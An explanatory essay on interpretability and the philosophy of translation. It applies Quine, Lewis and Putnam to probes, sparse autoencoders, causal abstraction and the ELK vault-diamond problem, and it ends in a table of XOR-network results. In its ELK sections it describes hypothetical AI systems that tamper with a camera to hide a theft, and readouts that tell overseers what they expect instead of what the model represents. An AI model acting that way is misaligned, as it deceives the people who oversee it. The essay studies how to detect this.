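# Is There One Correct Translation of an AI Model's Beliefs into Human Language?

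## What it means to translate a model's beliefs

Interpretability research tries to explain, in terms people can understand, what a trained AI model is doing. Some interpretability researchers want to examine the numbers inside a neural network, work out what the network believes about its current situation, and write that belief as a sentence in human language. This is a kind of translation, and philosophers have disagreed since 1960 about whether there is only one correct way to translate an unknown language.

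*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the example of an AI system that operates the machinery of a vault, where a camera films a diamond. The system contains a predictor, which takes the footage so far and a proposed series of actions and outputs the footage that would follow. The system tries many series of actions on the predictor and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some plans are too intricate for anyone to follow, and such a plan might tamper with the camera so that the footage stays reassuring while the diamond is taken. Watching the footage more closely may not help. *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's write-up of a contest on the same problem, describes two worlds with identical footage, one in which the diamond is safe and one in which a thief has it. But the predictor could hardly have predicted the footage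 correctly without representing the tampering somewhere. The aim of translating its beliefs is to find out whether it believes the diamond is still there.

The question itself is easy because, as Christiano and colleagues point out, it concerns an ordinary fact about a room. Matching it to what the network represents is harder. The network may track what occupies each point in space and contain nothing that corresponds neatly to "still on the pedestal".

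### From activations to beliefs

While a network processes an input, each of its layers holds a list of numbers called an activation. A readout is any procedure that takes a model's internal states and returns a claim in human language about what the model believes. A common kind is the probe, a small classifier trained on activations to predict whether some statement holds. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Chalmers (2025) describes a well-known example. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello, then trained probes that could detect from its activations whether, say, a black tile lay on square e4. But the researchers had the true state of the board to train and check the probes against, and the owner of the vault has no such record in the cases that matter.

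Researchers already use probes, which are classifiers trained to detect a model's underlying beliefs, as evidence in open disputes. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models from three families, with between 0.6 billion and 120 billion parameters, tended to deny being sentient, and that classifiers of this kind indicated the denials were sincere. That conclusion assumes that the classifiers translate a belief rather than detect something that tends to accompany one.

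Chalmers distinguishes conceptual interpretability, which identifies the concepts a system is using, from propositional interpretability, which identifies its attitudes to propositions. A proposition is what a full sentence expresses, and it can be true or false. An attitude is a stance towards a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it to be true, or giving it a probability of one in four.

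Current tools are better at translating concepts than beliefs. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. In 2024 Anthropic researchers applied one with 34 million units to the model Claude 3 Sonnet. Around a hundred units were active at any moment, and just under half of the 34 million seemed to stand for something a person could name, such as Rwanda, sadness or the Golden Gate Bridge.

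A list of active concepts doesn't determine what a system believes. If *kill* and *humans* are both active, Chalmers notes, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a complete proposition leaves the attitude open, since a system that represents an earthquake may be predicting one or trying to cause one. In the vault, *diamond* and *stolen* might both be active because the predictor represents the theft as a fact, or because it is computing what the camera would show if a theft took place. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt made some progress in 2024 on identifying how concepts combine. They trained one probe for names, one for countries, and a third to detect when a name and a country belong together, so that the combined readout is "Greg lives in Italy" and not just "Greg" and "Italy". Attitudes have proved harder to identify. Probing suits belief-like states,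 but Chalmers saw no obvious way to extend it to goals without independent information about what the goals are.

He calls the full ambition thought logging. A thought logger would take the facts about a network's algorithm and states, perhaps with some facts about its surroundings, and print a running list of its attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then the judgment, held with probability 0.8, that a certain queen move wins, and then the goal of making that move. Any such log has to be selective, because a system that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. One way to shorten the list is to log only the judgments active at the moment, which would show up in activations, and leave out the standing beliefs stored in the weights.

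### Starting without a dictionary

Quine (1960), in *Word and Object*, imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past, a villager says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess. She tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" in various situations and noting whether the villager assents. She also has to guess which words mean yes and no, and she tests this by repeating the villager's own remarks back to him and seeing which reply she gets. Even if the villager assents to "Gavagai" in exactly the situations where an English speaker would assent to "Rabbit", this doesn't show that the word *gavagai* refers to rabbits. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts and a brief stage in the life of a rabbit, and a word for either would have prompted the same assents.

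Quine argued that a linguist can't settle whether "gavagai" means "rabbit" or "rabbit part" by pointing at the rabbit's ear, then its foot, and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, the linguist must first have translated "is the same as", and the villager's phrase might mean "is part of the same rabbit as". If it does, "gavagai" can still mean "rabbit part". Quine concluded that linguists could write rival translation manuals, "all compatible with the totality of speech dispositions, yet incompatible with one another".

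Donald Davidson, Quine's student, turned radical translation into radical interpretation, which means working out a subject's beliefs, desires and meanings from scratch, with no dictionary. His interpreter also starts from behavior, but may assume that speakers hold true the sentences they sincerely utter. For example, the interpreter might observe that a speaker holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining near her. This depends on both what the words mean and what she believes about the weather, so the interpreter has to work out both from the same observation. Davidson provisionally settled the beliefs with a principle of charity, under which an interpreter should prefer translations that make the subject mostly right or rational. The interpreter then builds a theory that gives the conditions under which each of the speaker's sentences is true, and revises it as more utterances come in.

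Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, allowed far more evidence. His interpreter knows everything about a man named Karl as a physical system, including every particle and field, his whole history, and what would have happened to him under other conditions. The task is to "solve for the rest", which has three parts: Karl's beliefs and desires as expressed in the interpreter's language, the same beliefs and desires as expressed in Karl's language, and the meanings of Karl's sentences. Lewis insisted on keeping the two languages separate even if Karl turns out to speak English. The same caution applies to language models, because a model's ability to write fluent English does not establish how to translate its activations into English.

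Lewis offered this as a way to ask how far the physical facts determine the mental ones, and through what constraints, not as a research method. He listed six constraints, including charity, all drawn from common sense about persons. Another requires that the beliefs and desires an interpreter ascribes to Karl give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis thought that Davidson relied too much on language and too little on the rest of behavior. He wrote that Davidson's smaller problem might well be severely indeterminate by itself, while the full problem might have a fairly determinate solution.

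Chalmers starts from the computational facts about a system, a level between Davidson's behavior and Lewis's particles, and solves for the system's attitudes. For a neural network, these facts are its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history. Chalmers also includes facts about the environment, because on the most popular theories of mental content, two internally identical systems can have thoughts about different things. Suppose engineers trained one copy of the vault predictor on a real room and another on a simulated one, and both ended up with the same weights. On those theories, their states could still differ in content, and inspecting the weights would not reveal the difference.

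An interpreter who holds a network's weights has access to much more evidence than Quine's linguist. She can read every internal state at every step. She can rerun the network as often as she likes, on the same input or on one that differs in a single detail, without earlier runs affecting later ones. She can also change the internal states. In the Othello work, researchers changed an activation that their probe decoded as "black tile on e4" to one that it decoded as "white tile on e4", and the network's moves changed to suit a white tile. An intervention like this shows that the network uses the information in a state, whereas a probe alone shows only that the information is there. The interpreter may also have the training data, which is all the evidence the network learned from. Quine lacked this kind of access to speakers, but he also thought that looking deep into a speaker's head would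 be "inappropriate even if feasible", because he was interested in the usage that a community shares, whereas the interpreter is studying the private wiring of a network.

### Underdetermination and indeterminacy

Suppose two readouts both fit everything a researcher has seen so far. Perhaps one is correct and she needs more evidence to tell which. This problem, called underdetermination, occurs in every science. Or perhaps both would fit all possible evidence, and no further fact makes one of them correct. That problem is called indeterminacy, and more research cannot resolve it.

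Noam Chomsky doubted that the indeterminacy of translation differs from the ordinary underdetermination of theories by evidence. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he objected in 1968 that evidence always leaves room for rival theories, about trees and tables as much as about meanings, and that nobody infers from this that there are no facts about trees. Quine answered that translation has an additional problem. Even if two linguists agree on a complete physical theory of the world, they can ascribe different theories to the speaker they are translating, provided that both theories match his observation reports. The physics they share doesn't favor either ascription, and Quine held that if the physical facts don't settle a question, no other fact does.

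The argument depends heavily on which physical facts one counts. Quine counted the villager's dispositions to assent and dissent. For a network, the facts also include its activations and the effects of changing them. Anyone extending Quine's conclusion to readouts must show that these additional facts don't favor one rival translation over another either.

It matters just as much what the rivals disagree about. Call a difference between two readouts answer-changing if it makes them disagree about the truth of some sentence a user could ask about. Both of the following pairs translate a single internal state of the vault predictor:

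- "The diamond is on the pedestal" and "Undetached diamond parts are on the pedestal": an owner who asks whether the diamond is safe gets a yes either way.
- "The diamond is on the pedestal" and "The diamond is gone and the camera is showing a false picture": the owner gets a yes from one and a no from the other, so the difference is answer-changing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* distinguishes two kinds of indeterminacy in Quine's account of translation. In indeterminacy of reference, translations differ over what the parts of a sentence refer to but agree on the import of the whole. In holophrastic indeterminacy, they differ over the import of the whole sentence. Quine believed he had a "trivial proof" of the first, which used proxy functions to swap every object for another and adjusted the predicates to match. He had no proof or natural examples of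 the second, and in late work he called it a conjecture. The encyclopedia also identifies a weak point in the case for holophrastic indeterminacy. A good translation has to preserve the links among a speaker's sentences as well as their links to what the speaker perceives, and it is far from clear that two translation manuals could do both and still disagree about whole sentences.

Davidson gave the example of a woman who regularly calls emeralds "blue". One interpreter may decide that she means green by the word and has true beliefs about emeralds, while another decides that she means blue and has false ones. Davidson held that nothing in the world settles which interpreter is right, and that this should not cause alarm, since people measure temperature in both Fahrenheit and centigrade without doubting that temperature is real. But the comparison is reassuring only to someone who knows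 which scale is in use. A user who asks "does she believe that emeralds are green?" gets opposite answers from the two interpreters. The example also looks weaker when the evidence includes more than what she says about emeralds. If she is asked to fetch something that matches the grass and comes back with an emerald, that supports the first interpretation.

Lewis would have expected something like this. He granted that the facts may never settle how to parse Karl's sentences into meaningful parts, and that some looseness arises when no interpretation fits all the constraints perfectly and several compromises are equally good. But he refused to accept that two interpretations could fit every constraint perfectly and still differ over Karl's beliefs. If anyone proved that they could, he wrote, it would show only that "we have not yet found all the constraints". He called this a credo, and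 it is weak as an argument because no counterexample could count against it. It is more useful as advice to keep looking for constraints when stuck with two readouts.

### What a unique faithful translation requires

Anyone who speaks of *the* translation of a model's beliefs assumes that a faithful translation exists, that there is only one, and that an interpreter can find it.

A model's beliefs may not have a correct translation. Lewis considered it a well-confirmed empirical fact that almost every human has some system of beliefs and desires that fits the constraints, but the evidence for this comes from humans. A network might have states that guide its outputs but that no human sentence expresses. Chalmers allows for this and suggests that a thought log may need new notation, which would describe such states imperfectly.

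Some philosophers deny that models have beliefs to translate, because they think belief requires consciousness, understanding, or a mind. Others think it requires a particular inner structure, such as a sentence in an internal language of thought. Interpretationists disagree. As *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains, they hold that having beliefs and desires is just behaving in a way that makes sense as rational in light of them. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) takes a similar, pragmatic view, attributing a belief to a system to the extent that doing so predicts its behavior. But it warns that this is difficult with language models, because a change of context easily alters what they seem to believe. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests such predictions on one-off decision problems and finds belief a useful abstraction there, but concedes that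 a skeptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything. Chalmers avoids the dispute by using what he calls generalized propositional attitudes, which are states that represent the world or aim at some outcome, whether or not the system that has them has a mind. A thermostat has such states, since it can represent the room as being at 60 degrees and aim at 70. They are enough for the vault case, because if the predictor represents the diamond as gone, the diamond's owner wants to be told, whether or not that representation counts as a belief.

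Whether a correct translation exists is a separate question from whether there is only one. In *Quine's Indeterminacy*, George presents Quine's doctrine as the claim that if there is a correct way of assigning meanings to another speaker's sentences, then there are many equally correct ways. Rejecting uniqueness therefore doesn't imply that every translation is bad.

Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, used a pocket calculator to illustrate a further source of plurality. A certain hardware state of the Texas Instruments 58C counts as having a particular number in register 17 because of the role that state plays in 58Cs generally, even in a defective unit where it plays some other role. By the same reasoning, the right interpretation of Karl is the one that the best scheme for his kind assigns to him. If broader and narrower kinds yield conflicting schemes, his attitudes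 are to that extent indeterminate. Two neural networks with the same architecture can have quite different weights, and it is unclear whether a network's kind is its architecture, its training run, or that one network alone. Where the best schemes conflict, Lewis saw two ways to continue talking about Karl's beliefs, the more cautious of which keeps only what all the schemes agree on. This would often be enough for the vault's owner, who can act without knowing which readout is right if every surviving readout shows that the diamond is gone.

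Even if there is one correct translation, people still have to find it. Lewis could ignore this problem because he used his all-knowing interpreter to dramatize a question about which facts determine which others. Chalmers thinks AI has brought the exercise closer to a real-life task, since people can now know nearly everything about the system they are interpreting. But they can know every number in a network without knowing which readout to trust. Christiano and colleagues consider training a readout on situations where people can be sure of the answer. A direct translator, which puts the predictor's own picture of the room into human terms, would get all of these right. So would a human simulator, which outputs what a person would conclude from the same footage. As long as the people giving the answers make no mistakes, the two have the same training loss, and they give different answers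 only when the footage is misleading.

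## Changing what the words refer to while every sentence stays true

The "rabbit part" translation of "gavagai" needed an unusual translation of "is the same as". Quine's proxy functions produce rival translations while leaving the translation of such words unchanged. A proxy function assigns each object a proxy, and no two objects share one. The translator takes each name to refer to the proxy of what it usually refers to, and each predicate to be true of the proxies of the things it is usually true of. In one of Quine's examples, the proxy of a physical object is the rest of the universe. "Flopsy" then refers to everything except Flopsy, and "is a rabbit" is true of anything that is the universe minus a rabbit. "Flopsy is a rabbit" is true on both readings. If the linguist points to a rabbit's ear and then its foot and asks whether this is the same gavagai, the answer is yes on both readings,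 because one rabbit has one proxy.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam popularized a closely related argument in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). His version uses a permutation, a proxy function that reshuffles the objects in a collection. Williams (2005), in *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, explains it with an interpretation on which "Billy" refers to the Taj Mahal and "Taj Mahal" refers to Billy. If nothing else changed, "Billy is a person" would become false. So the interpreter also changes the predicates, making "is a person" true of the Taj Mahal and false of Billy, and the two changes cancel out, so the sentence stays true.

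### A worked example

A vault contains a diamond *a* and a pedestal *b*, and a guard *c* is standing outside it. "The diamond" names *a*, "the pedestal" names *b*, and "the guard" names *c*. The predicate "in the vault" is true of *a* and *b*. We then apply a permutation that sends *a* to *b*, *b* to *c*, and *c* to *a*. "The diamond" now names *b*, "the pedestal" names *c*, and "the guard" names *a*, while "in the vault" is true of *b* and *c*.

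| Sentence | Usual reading | Permuted reading | Truth value on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is in the vault | *a* is one of *a*, *b* | *b* is one of *b*, *c* | True |
| The pedestal is in the vault | *b* is one of *a*, *b* | *c* is one of *b*, *c* | True |
| The guard is in the vault | *c* is one of *a*, *b* | *a* is one of *b*, *c* | False |

Relations work the same way. "Is on" usually holds of the pair (*a*, *b*), because the diamond is on the pedestal. After the permutation it holds of (*b*, *c*), the new referents of "the diamond" and "the pedestal", so "The diamond is on the pedestal" stays true. But the permutation has to apply to both names and predicates. If it applied only to names, "The guard is in the vault" would become true, since "the guard" would name *a* and "in the vault" would still be true of *a*.

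For the general proof, call the permutation π. Suppose a name usually refers to *x* and a predicate is usually true of the members of a set *E*. On the permuted reading, the name refers to π(*x*) and the predicate is true of the members of π(*E*), the set of objects to which π sends the members of *E*. Since π never sends two objects to the same object, π(*x*) is in π(*E*) exactly when *x* is in *E*. Every simple sentence therefore keeps its truth value. So do sentences built with "not" and "and", whose truth values depend only on those of their parts. Sentences with "something" and "everything" keep theirs too, because π rearranges the objects without adding or removing any.

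The match also holds when the facts change. If a thief takes the diamond, "in the vault" is true only of *b* on the usual reading and only of *c* on the permuted one. Since "the diamond" refers to *b* on the permuted reading, "The diamond is in the vault" is false there too, as it should be. Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, makes the general point that a permuted interpretation can give every sentence the same truth conditions as the original, so that each sentence is true in exactly the same situations on both.

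Two readouts that differ only by a permutation print the same sentences, so the vault's owner can rely on either. Philosophers still disagree about whether to accept the permutation result. Davidson did, but Williams finds it intolerable that "London" might as well refer to Sydney. The owner doesn't need to take a side, but an engineer might if she uses the readout's dictionary one word at a time. If she wants to edit the network's representation of the diamond and looks up "the diamond" in a permuted dictionary, she will edit the representation of the pedestal instead.

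### When only the teacher's answers have to come out true

A permutation is harmless because it preserves the truth value of every sentence. Training a readout imposes a much weaker condition, which covers only the sentences a teacher has labeled. Suppose the diamond and its pedestal are both in the vault, and the teacher labels "The diamond is in the vault" true and "The guard is in the vault" false. A readout could get both right while pairing "the diamond" with the predictor's representation of the pedestal and leaving "in the vault" unchanged. If a thief then takes the diamond and leaves the pedestal, the readout still labels the first sentence true. This difference is answer-changing because the readout changes what "the diamond" refers to without making the compensating change to "in the vault".

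The pseudonymous writer c.trout argued in a 2022 Alignment Forum post, *For ELK truth is mostly a distraction*, that training will produce readouts like this by default. (ELK is short for "eliciting latent knowledge".) The post treats training as a logician's search problem. The teacher's answers are a set of sentences, the predictor's network is a collection of objects, and the readout is a dictionary that assigns pieces of the network to names and predicates. A sentence is true in the model-theoretic sense if some such assignment makes it true, even if that assignment is not the intended one. c.trout argues that this kind of truth is easy to achieve, because a large network is likely to offer many assignments that make a small set of sentences true. One of them pairs "diamond" with the predictor's representation of diamonds, but a scrambled one might pair it with the representation of eggs.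 If the teacher has made a mistake, the scrambled assignment may even score better, because the intended dictionary makes the mistaken answer false and training will favor one that makes it true.

More data should eliminate many scrambled dictionaries, as c.trout grants, because accidental correlations eventually break down and few things in the world have exactly the same structure. But adding sentences that follow logically from the old ones eliminates none, since any assignment that makes a set of sentences true also makes their logical consequences true. A researcher who tests a readout on the logical consequences of its training answers will therefore see a perfect score whether or not the dictionary is scrambled.

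An honest readout can still use words for the wrong things. c.trout calls a translator honest if it never changes the truth values that the predictor gives to sentences under the translator's dictionary. A dishonest translator might work out that the diamond is gone and then print what the teacher expects. The readout that uses "the diamond" for the pedestal is honest in this sense, because it accurately reports that the pedestal is in the vault but calls it "the diamond". Both parties to a conversation can correct a human translator who makes this mistake, but the readout gets no such correction from the predictor.

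The post's most extreme example is a readout called a Gödelizer. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the logic of "not", "and", "some" and "every", has an interpretation on which all of them are true. A Gödelizer predicts what the teacher would answer, then constructs a dictionary for the predictor's network that makes this answer true. It gives the same answers as a human simulator while meeting the definition of an honest translator. It could even construct a new dictionary for each question.

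c.trout concedes that this sounds contrived, since a readout that has already predicted the teacher's answer has no need of a dictionary to justify it. The post suggests that a readout might learn to produce such dictionaries without explicitly predicting the answers first. That is speculation, and no experiment supports it. The example does establish something more modest: a guarantee that the readout applies its dictionary honestly puts no constraint on which dictionary it applies.

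The predictor runs thousands of times, with different activations each time, and the post treats each run as needing its own interpretation. This affects the argument, although c.trout doubts it. A readout that can choose a new dictionary for every run can almost always make the teacher's answers true, while a readout with a fixed dictionary faces a new test on every run. If it had to stay fixed, the dictionary that confuses the diamond with the pedestal would fail the first time someone removed the diamond and the teacher knew about it, but cases where the teacher doesn't know would remain dangerous.

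In the post, c.trout argues against rewarding readouts for truth. A readout trained to state what is really in the vault has to work out what is true as well as translate, and it will misreport the predictor's beliefs wherever the predictor is mistaken. Instead, c.trout proposes training readouts to imitate interpretability experts, who look at the network's structure, and perhaps tracking each of the network's terms from its origin in training. A readout that imitates experts will copy their systematic mistakes. The experts also need their own reason to pair "diamond" with one piece of the network rather than another.

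### Lewis's eligible referents

Putnam went beyond translation and argued that a theory which is ideal by every test people could apply cannot be false. *Putnam's Paradox* (Lewis, 1984) reconstructs the argument. Suppose the only constraint on what our words refer to is that they must make our total theory of the world true. Almost any world with enough things in it can make almost any consistent theory true. If the theory is true of some collection of objects, an interpreter can pair those objects one-to-one with things in the actual world and reinterpret the theory's words to refer to those things. So our total theory is bound to be true, whatever the world is like.

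Lewis found this conclusion incredible and inferred that something else must constrain reference. *Lewis on magnetism* emphasizes that the paradox is about the truth values of whole sentences, and that the missing constraint is supposed to make some sentences false that would otherwise be true. A readout's training also lacks such a constraint. If the teacher says that the diamond is safe but the predictor represents it as gone, a good dictionary has to make the teacher's sentence false.

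Lewis took his constraint from the philosopher G. H. Merrill, who had recommended it to realists but was not one himself. Some things and classes of things are more natural than others, in that their boundaries follow real similarities and differences, and Lewis held that this makes them more eligible as referents. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he compares a cat named Bruce with the cat-shaped chunk of miscellaneous matter that is always a few steps behind him. Density and chemistry change abruptly at Bruce's edges, but little changes at the edges of the chunk, so the chunk is a far worse candidate for the referent of "Bruce". Among properties, green is more natural than *grue*, a property invented by philosophers that belongs to things that are green before a certain date and blue afterwards.

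Eligibility comes in degrees. The perfectly natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge, and anything else is less natural the longer the chain of definitions needed to connect it to them. Random assortments of objects need far longer chains than cats and pencils, which already need long ones. The best interpretation is the one that best balances using eligible referents against making the theory true. Since people can refer to grue if they go to enough trouble, a very unnatural referent sometimes wins. Lewis thought undetached rabbit parts were hardly less eligible than rabbits, so eligibility does little to decide between them, but that choice changes no answers.

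Putnam objected that any constraint of this kind is just more theory. If a philosopher says that words refer to eligible things, this adds sentences to our total theory, and those sentences need interpreting too. A perverse interpreter can reinterpret "eligible" along with everything else, so that "Words refer to eligible things" is still true. According to Lewis, this confuses making the sentences about eligibility true, which is easy, with actually assigning eligible referents, which an interpretation may fail to do whatever anyone says about it. Putnam held that "we interpret our languages or nothing does", so a constraint exists only if people stipulate it. Lewis rejected that premise. He admitted that a determined skeptic can ask what the words in each new answer refer to and never lose the debate, but he thought this was a fact about the rules of debate and had no bearing on reference.

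Lewis's distinction is easier to see in machine learning. An engineer could add the sentence "'Diamond' refers to the most natural candidate" to the training set and label it true, but the readout could fit that sentence as easily as any other. She could instead change the training procedure to penalize unnatural dictionaries. The penalty applies to the dictionary itself, whatever meaning the readout assigns to the word "natural".

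Lewis also thought the problem would come back if philosophers set language aside and interpreted thoughts directly. His example describes an agent with two functions, *C*, which assigns probabilities to possible worlds, and *V*, which assigns values to them. The pair fits the agent if, after any evidence, what the agent does has at least as high an expected value as any alternative. Two worlds count as equivalent if the agent receives the same evidence and behaves the same way in both. Fit depends only on the total probability of each group of equivalent worlds and on the expected value within the group. An interpreter can therefore swap the probabilities and values of two equivalent worlds, and the functions will fit the agent equally well.

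Suppose a system that runs a vault receives the same footage and does the same things whether the diamond is safe or a thief has faked the footage. On one interpretation, the system gives probability 0.9 to the diamond being safe and 0.1 to the theft. Another interpretation swaps these probabilities and swaps the system's values to match. Both fit its behavior equally well, so this exchange can change the answer to whether the system believes the diamond is safe. Lewis relied on principles of charity to exclude perverse interpretations, and eligibility was part of what he meant by charity. A charitable interpreter assumes that people tend to believe things are green rather than grue.

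### How a perverse interpretation can win

Eligibility deals fairly well with permutations. To say what "in the vault" is true of on the permuted reading, an interpreter needs something like "the things that the permutation makes out of the things in the vault", which contains the ordinary description and adds to it. Williams points out that if the ordinary definition takes *n* symbols, the only permuted definition that anyone can generally supply takes at least *n* + 1. He adds that this doesn't guarantee the permuted reading has no shorter definition, since one might exist that nobody has found. And if the objects have a symmetry, as the complex numbers do, swapping each one with its mirror image may not make the definition any longer.

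Williams's main objection uses interpretations built from a theory's own sentences rather than from the ordinary interpretation. The logician Leon Henkin showed how to build one for any consistent first-order theory. Williams illustrates the method with a theory that has only two sentences, "Something is a dog" and "Something is not a dog". We first invent a name for an example of each, say "Fido" for the dog and "Betsy" for the thing that isn't a dog. We then extend the theory until it settles every question that its vocabulary can express. Finally, we interpret "Fido" as referring to the number 0, "Betsy" as referring to the number 1, and "is a dog" as true of 0 only. Both original sentences are true under this interpretation, but they are about numbers instead of dogs.

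A richer theory works the same way. Suppose everything people consider too obvious to question is consistent with there being exactly *n* things. Then there is an interpretation on which all of it is true of the numbers below *n*. The interpreter can specify this interpretation by listing the numbers each predicate is true of. The list will be enormous, but it has a fixed length, which Williams calls *m*. On Lewis's measure, the ordinary interpretation scores better than this one only if the definitions of "dog", "table" and the rest, written in the terms of fundamental physics, are shorter than *m* in total.

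Williams imagines a world exactly like ours from quarks upward, except that its quarks are made of still smaller particles. Definitions in terms of fundamental physics are longer in that world, because each must also say how to build a quark, and every further layer of particles makes them longer again. The list of numbers stays the same length, since people in all these worlds find the same things obvious. With enough layers, the list is shorter than the definitions, and Lewis's theory then implies that people's words refer to numbers, even though those people behave exactly as we do. This is worse than indeterminacy, because the theory definitely favors a wrong answer. Williams argues that, for all anyone knows, our own world has enough layers for this to happen.

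Williams targets the version of Lewis's theory in which interpretation has to make a body of accepted sentences true. He leaves open whether Lewis's other account, based on linguistic conventions, has the same problem. The argument depends on Lewis's assumption that only fundamental physics contains perfectly natural properties. If being a dog could be perfectly natural, extra layers of particles would not lengthen its definition. Williams thinks allowing this would add a lot to metaphysics for the sake of a theory of meaning.

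### What a measure of naturalness would need for network states

To use Lewis's idea to choose between readouts, we have to replace "natural" with something we can compute. According to Williams (2011), Lewis's version requires a fixed language whose predicates all stand for perfectly natural properties, a rule for measuring the length of definitions in that language, and scores that can be added up over a whole dictionary.

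The fixed language is the hardest to get right, and simplicity means nothing without one. Lewis observed that any theory, however complicated, can be stated in one short sentence if its author may invent a predicate that means "belongs to a world where this theory is true". A readout's designer could cheat in the same way by treating "whatever makes the teacher answer yes" as a basic property of the network, so she has to choose the vocabulary before seeing which dictionaries it favors.

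For a network, an obvious choice is its weights and the activations of individual units. This has one advantage over physics, because engineers know that this is the lowest level of description of the network's computation. But in parts of many networks, an engineer can rotate the axes used to measure the activations and adjust the neighboring weights to compensate, without changing any output. A property that was simple in terms of single units may then take thousands of units to describe. A good measure of simplicity should give the property the same score before and after the rotation, since the network computes the same thing.

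A modified form of Williams's objection applies here too. A readout could be a table that lists the activations from each labeled case with the teacher's answer. The table's length depends mainly on the number of labels, whereas a definition of the predictor's representation of the diamond, written out weight by weight, might get longer as the network grows. If it does, then past some size a measure that counts from the weights up would rank the table as simpler. Unlike Williams's interpreter, engineers can run the network on new inputs that the table doesn't cover, but this shows which readout is right only when they know what happened to the diamond.

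The entry for "diamond" would be shorter if definitions could start from larger units, such as a direction in an activation, just as the definition of "dog" would be shorter if it could start from natural properties above the level of physics. Restricting probes to linear maps is one way to do this. The designer then needs a reason to think that the network uses these larger units. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* describes a skeptical view that differences in naturalness only reflect people's interests and purposes. If that were true of a measure of naturalness for network states, the measure would favor states that people find easy to name, whether or not the predictor used them.

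Causal role is a better basis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis's Metaphysics* quotes Lewis's complaint that if any class of things counts as a property, properties "carve reality at the joints—and everywhere else as well", and that almost all of them are causally irrelevant. The same is true of classes of activations. A natural state of the network would be one that later computations use as a unit, so that changing it has consistent effects across many inputs. Engineers can test for this without asking the teacher about the vault. The test would count against a dictionary that pairs "diamond" with a random assortment of activations. It would be weaker evidence against the one that pairs "diamond" with the pedestal, since the predictor presumably has a natural representation of the pedestal too.

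The designer must also decide how many disagreements with the teacher's labels to accept in exchange for a more natural dictionary. When the teacher mislabels an example, the correct dictionary disagrees with the label, but a scrambled one may not. The correct dictionary therefore scores better only if its advantage in naturalness outweighs the penalty for those disagreements. If the weight on naturalness is too low, the readout will learn the teacher's mistakes. If it is too high, the readout may settle on a simple state that isn't about the diamond and treat the teacher's correct answers as errors.

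## Several algorithms can fit the same network

Two systems can behave identically but work differently inside, so behavior alone doesn't determine which algorithm a network runs. Causal abstraction is a method for testing a proposed algorithm against the network's internal workings. In 2025, two groups of researchers showed that many different algorithms can pass this test on the same network.

### How causal abstraction works

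A researcher first proposes an algorithm that might explain how the network does some task. The algorithm has inputs, an output, and intermediate variables that hold the results of the steps in between. She then chooses an alignment map, a function that pairs the network's internal states with these variables. For example, an algorithm for the vault predictor might have a variable for whether the diamond is on the pedestal, and the alignment map would determine which activations count as "yes" and which as "no".

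She tests the pairing with interchange interventions. She runs the network on one input and records the activations paired with a variable. Then she runs it on a second input and, partway through, replaces those activations with the recorded ones. She makes the same swap in the algorithm and checks whether its output matches the network's. If she copies the diamond's state from a run with an ordinary theft into a run without one, the predictor should forecast footage of an empty pedestal. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the fraction of swaps after which the two outputs match.

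The result depends on the alignment map. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a small network that computes "and", with 1 for true and 0 for false. The network has two hidden units, h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂, and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is positive. That happens only for the input (1, 1), where the expression equals 0.08.

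Suppose a researcher pairs the first hidden unit with the first input and the second with the second. She copies h₁ from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1). With the matching swap, the algorithm computes "true and true" and outputs "true". In the network, h₁ is now 0.60 and h₂ is 0.94, which gives −0.26, so the network outputs "false" and the pairing fails. But the network's weights only rotate the two inputs by 20 degrees. If she rotates the hidden units back before each swap, the first coordinate is exactly x₁ and the second exactly x₂, and every swap matches.

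Geiger and colleagues developed distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find a good rotation. They applied it to a network that sees two pairs of items and judges whether the items match in both pairs or in neither. An algorithm that compares the items within each pair and then compares the two results fit the network with 100% accuracy. They also tested a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word. An algorithm with a variable for whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal", also fit with 100% accuracy.

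Closer inspection showed that the language model's supposed entailment variable was two separate representations, one for each word. A readout based on the perfect score would have wrongly included the judgment that dogs are mammals, when the model had so far stored only "dog" and "mammal".

### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether tests like these ever rule out all but one explanation. They trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes XOR ("exclusive or"), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

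Interpretability researchers commonly take one of two approaches. Some first look for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces its behavior on its own, and then work out what each unit in it computes. Others start with an algorithm and then search for where the network runs it. Both approaches take two steps to determine what the network computes and where, and Méloux and colleagues found several answers at each step of both.

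| Question | Answers that passed for the XOR network |
|---|---|
| Which circuit does the work? | 85 circuits, each computing XOR perfectly |
| What does a given circuit compute? | 535.8 interpretations per circuit, on average |
| Which algorithm does the network run? | Both of the two algorithms tested |
| Where does it run them? | 159 placements across the two algorithms, all with 100% accuracy |

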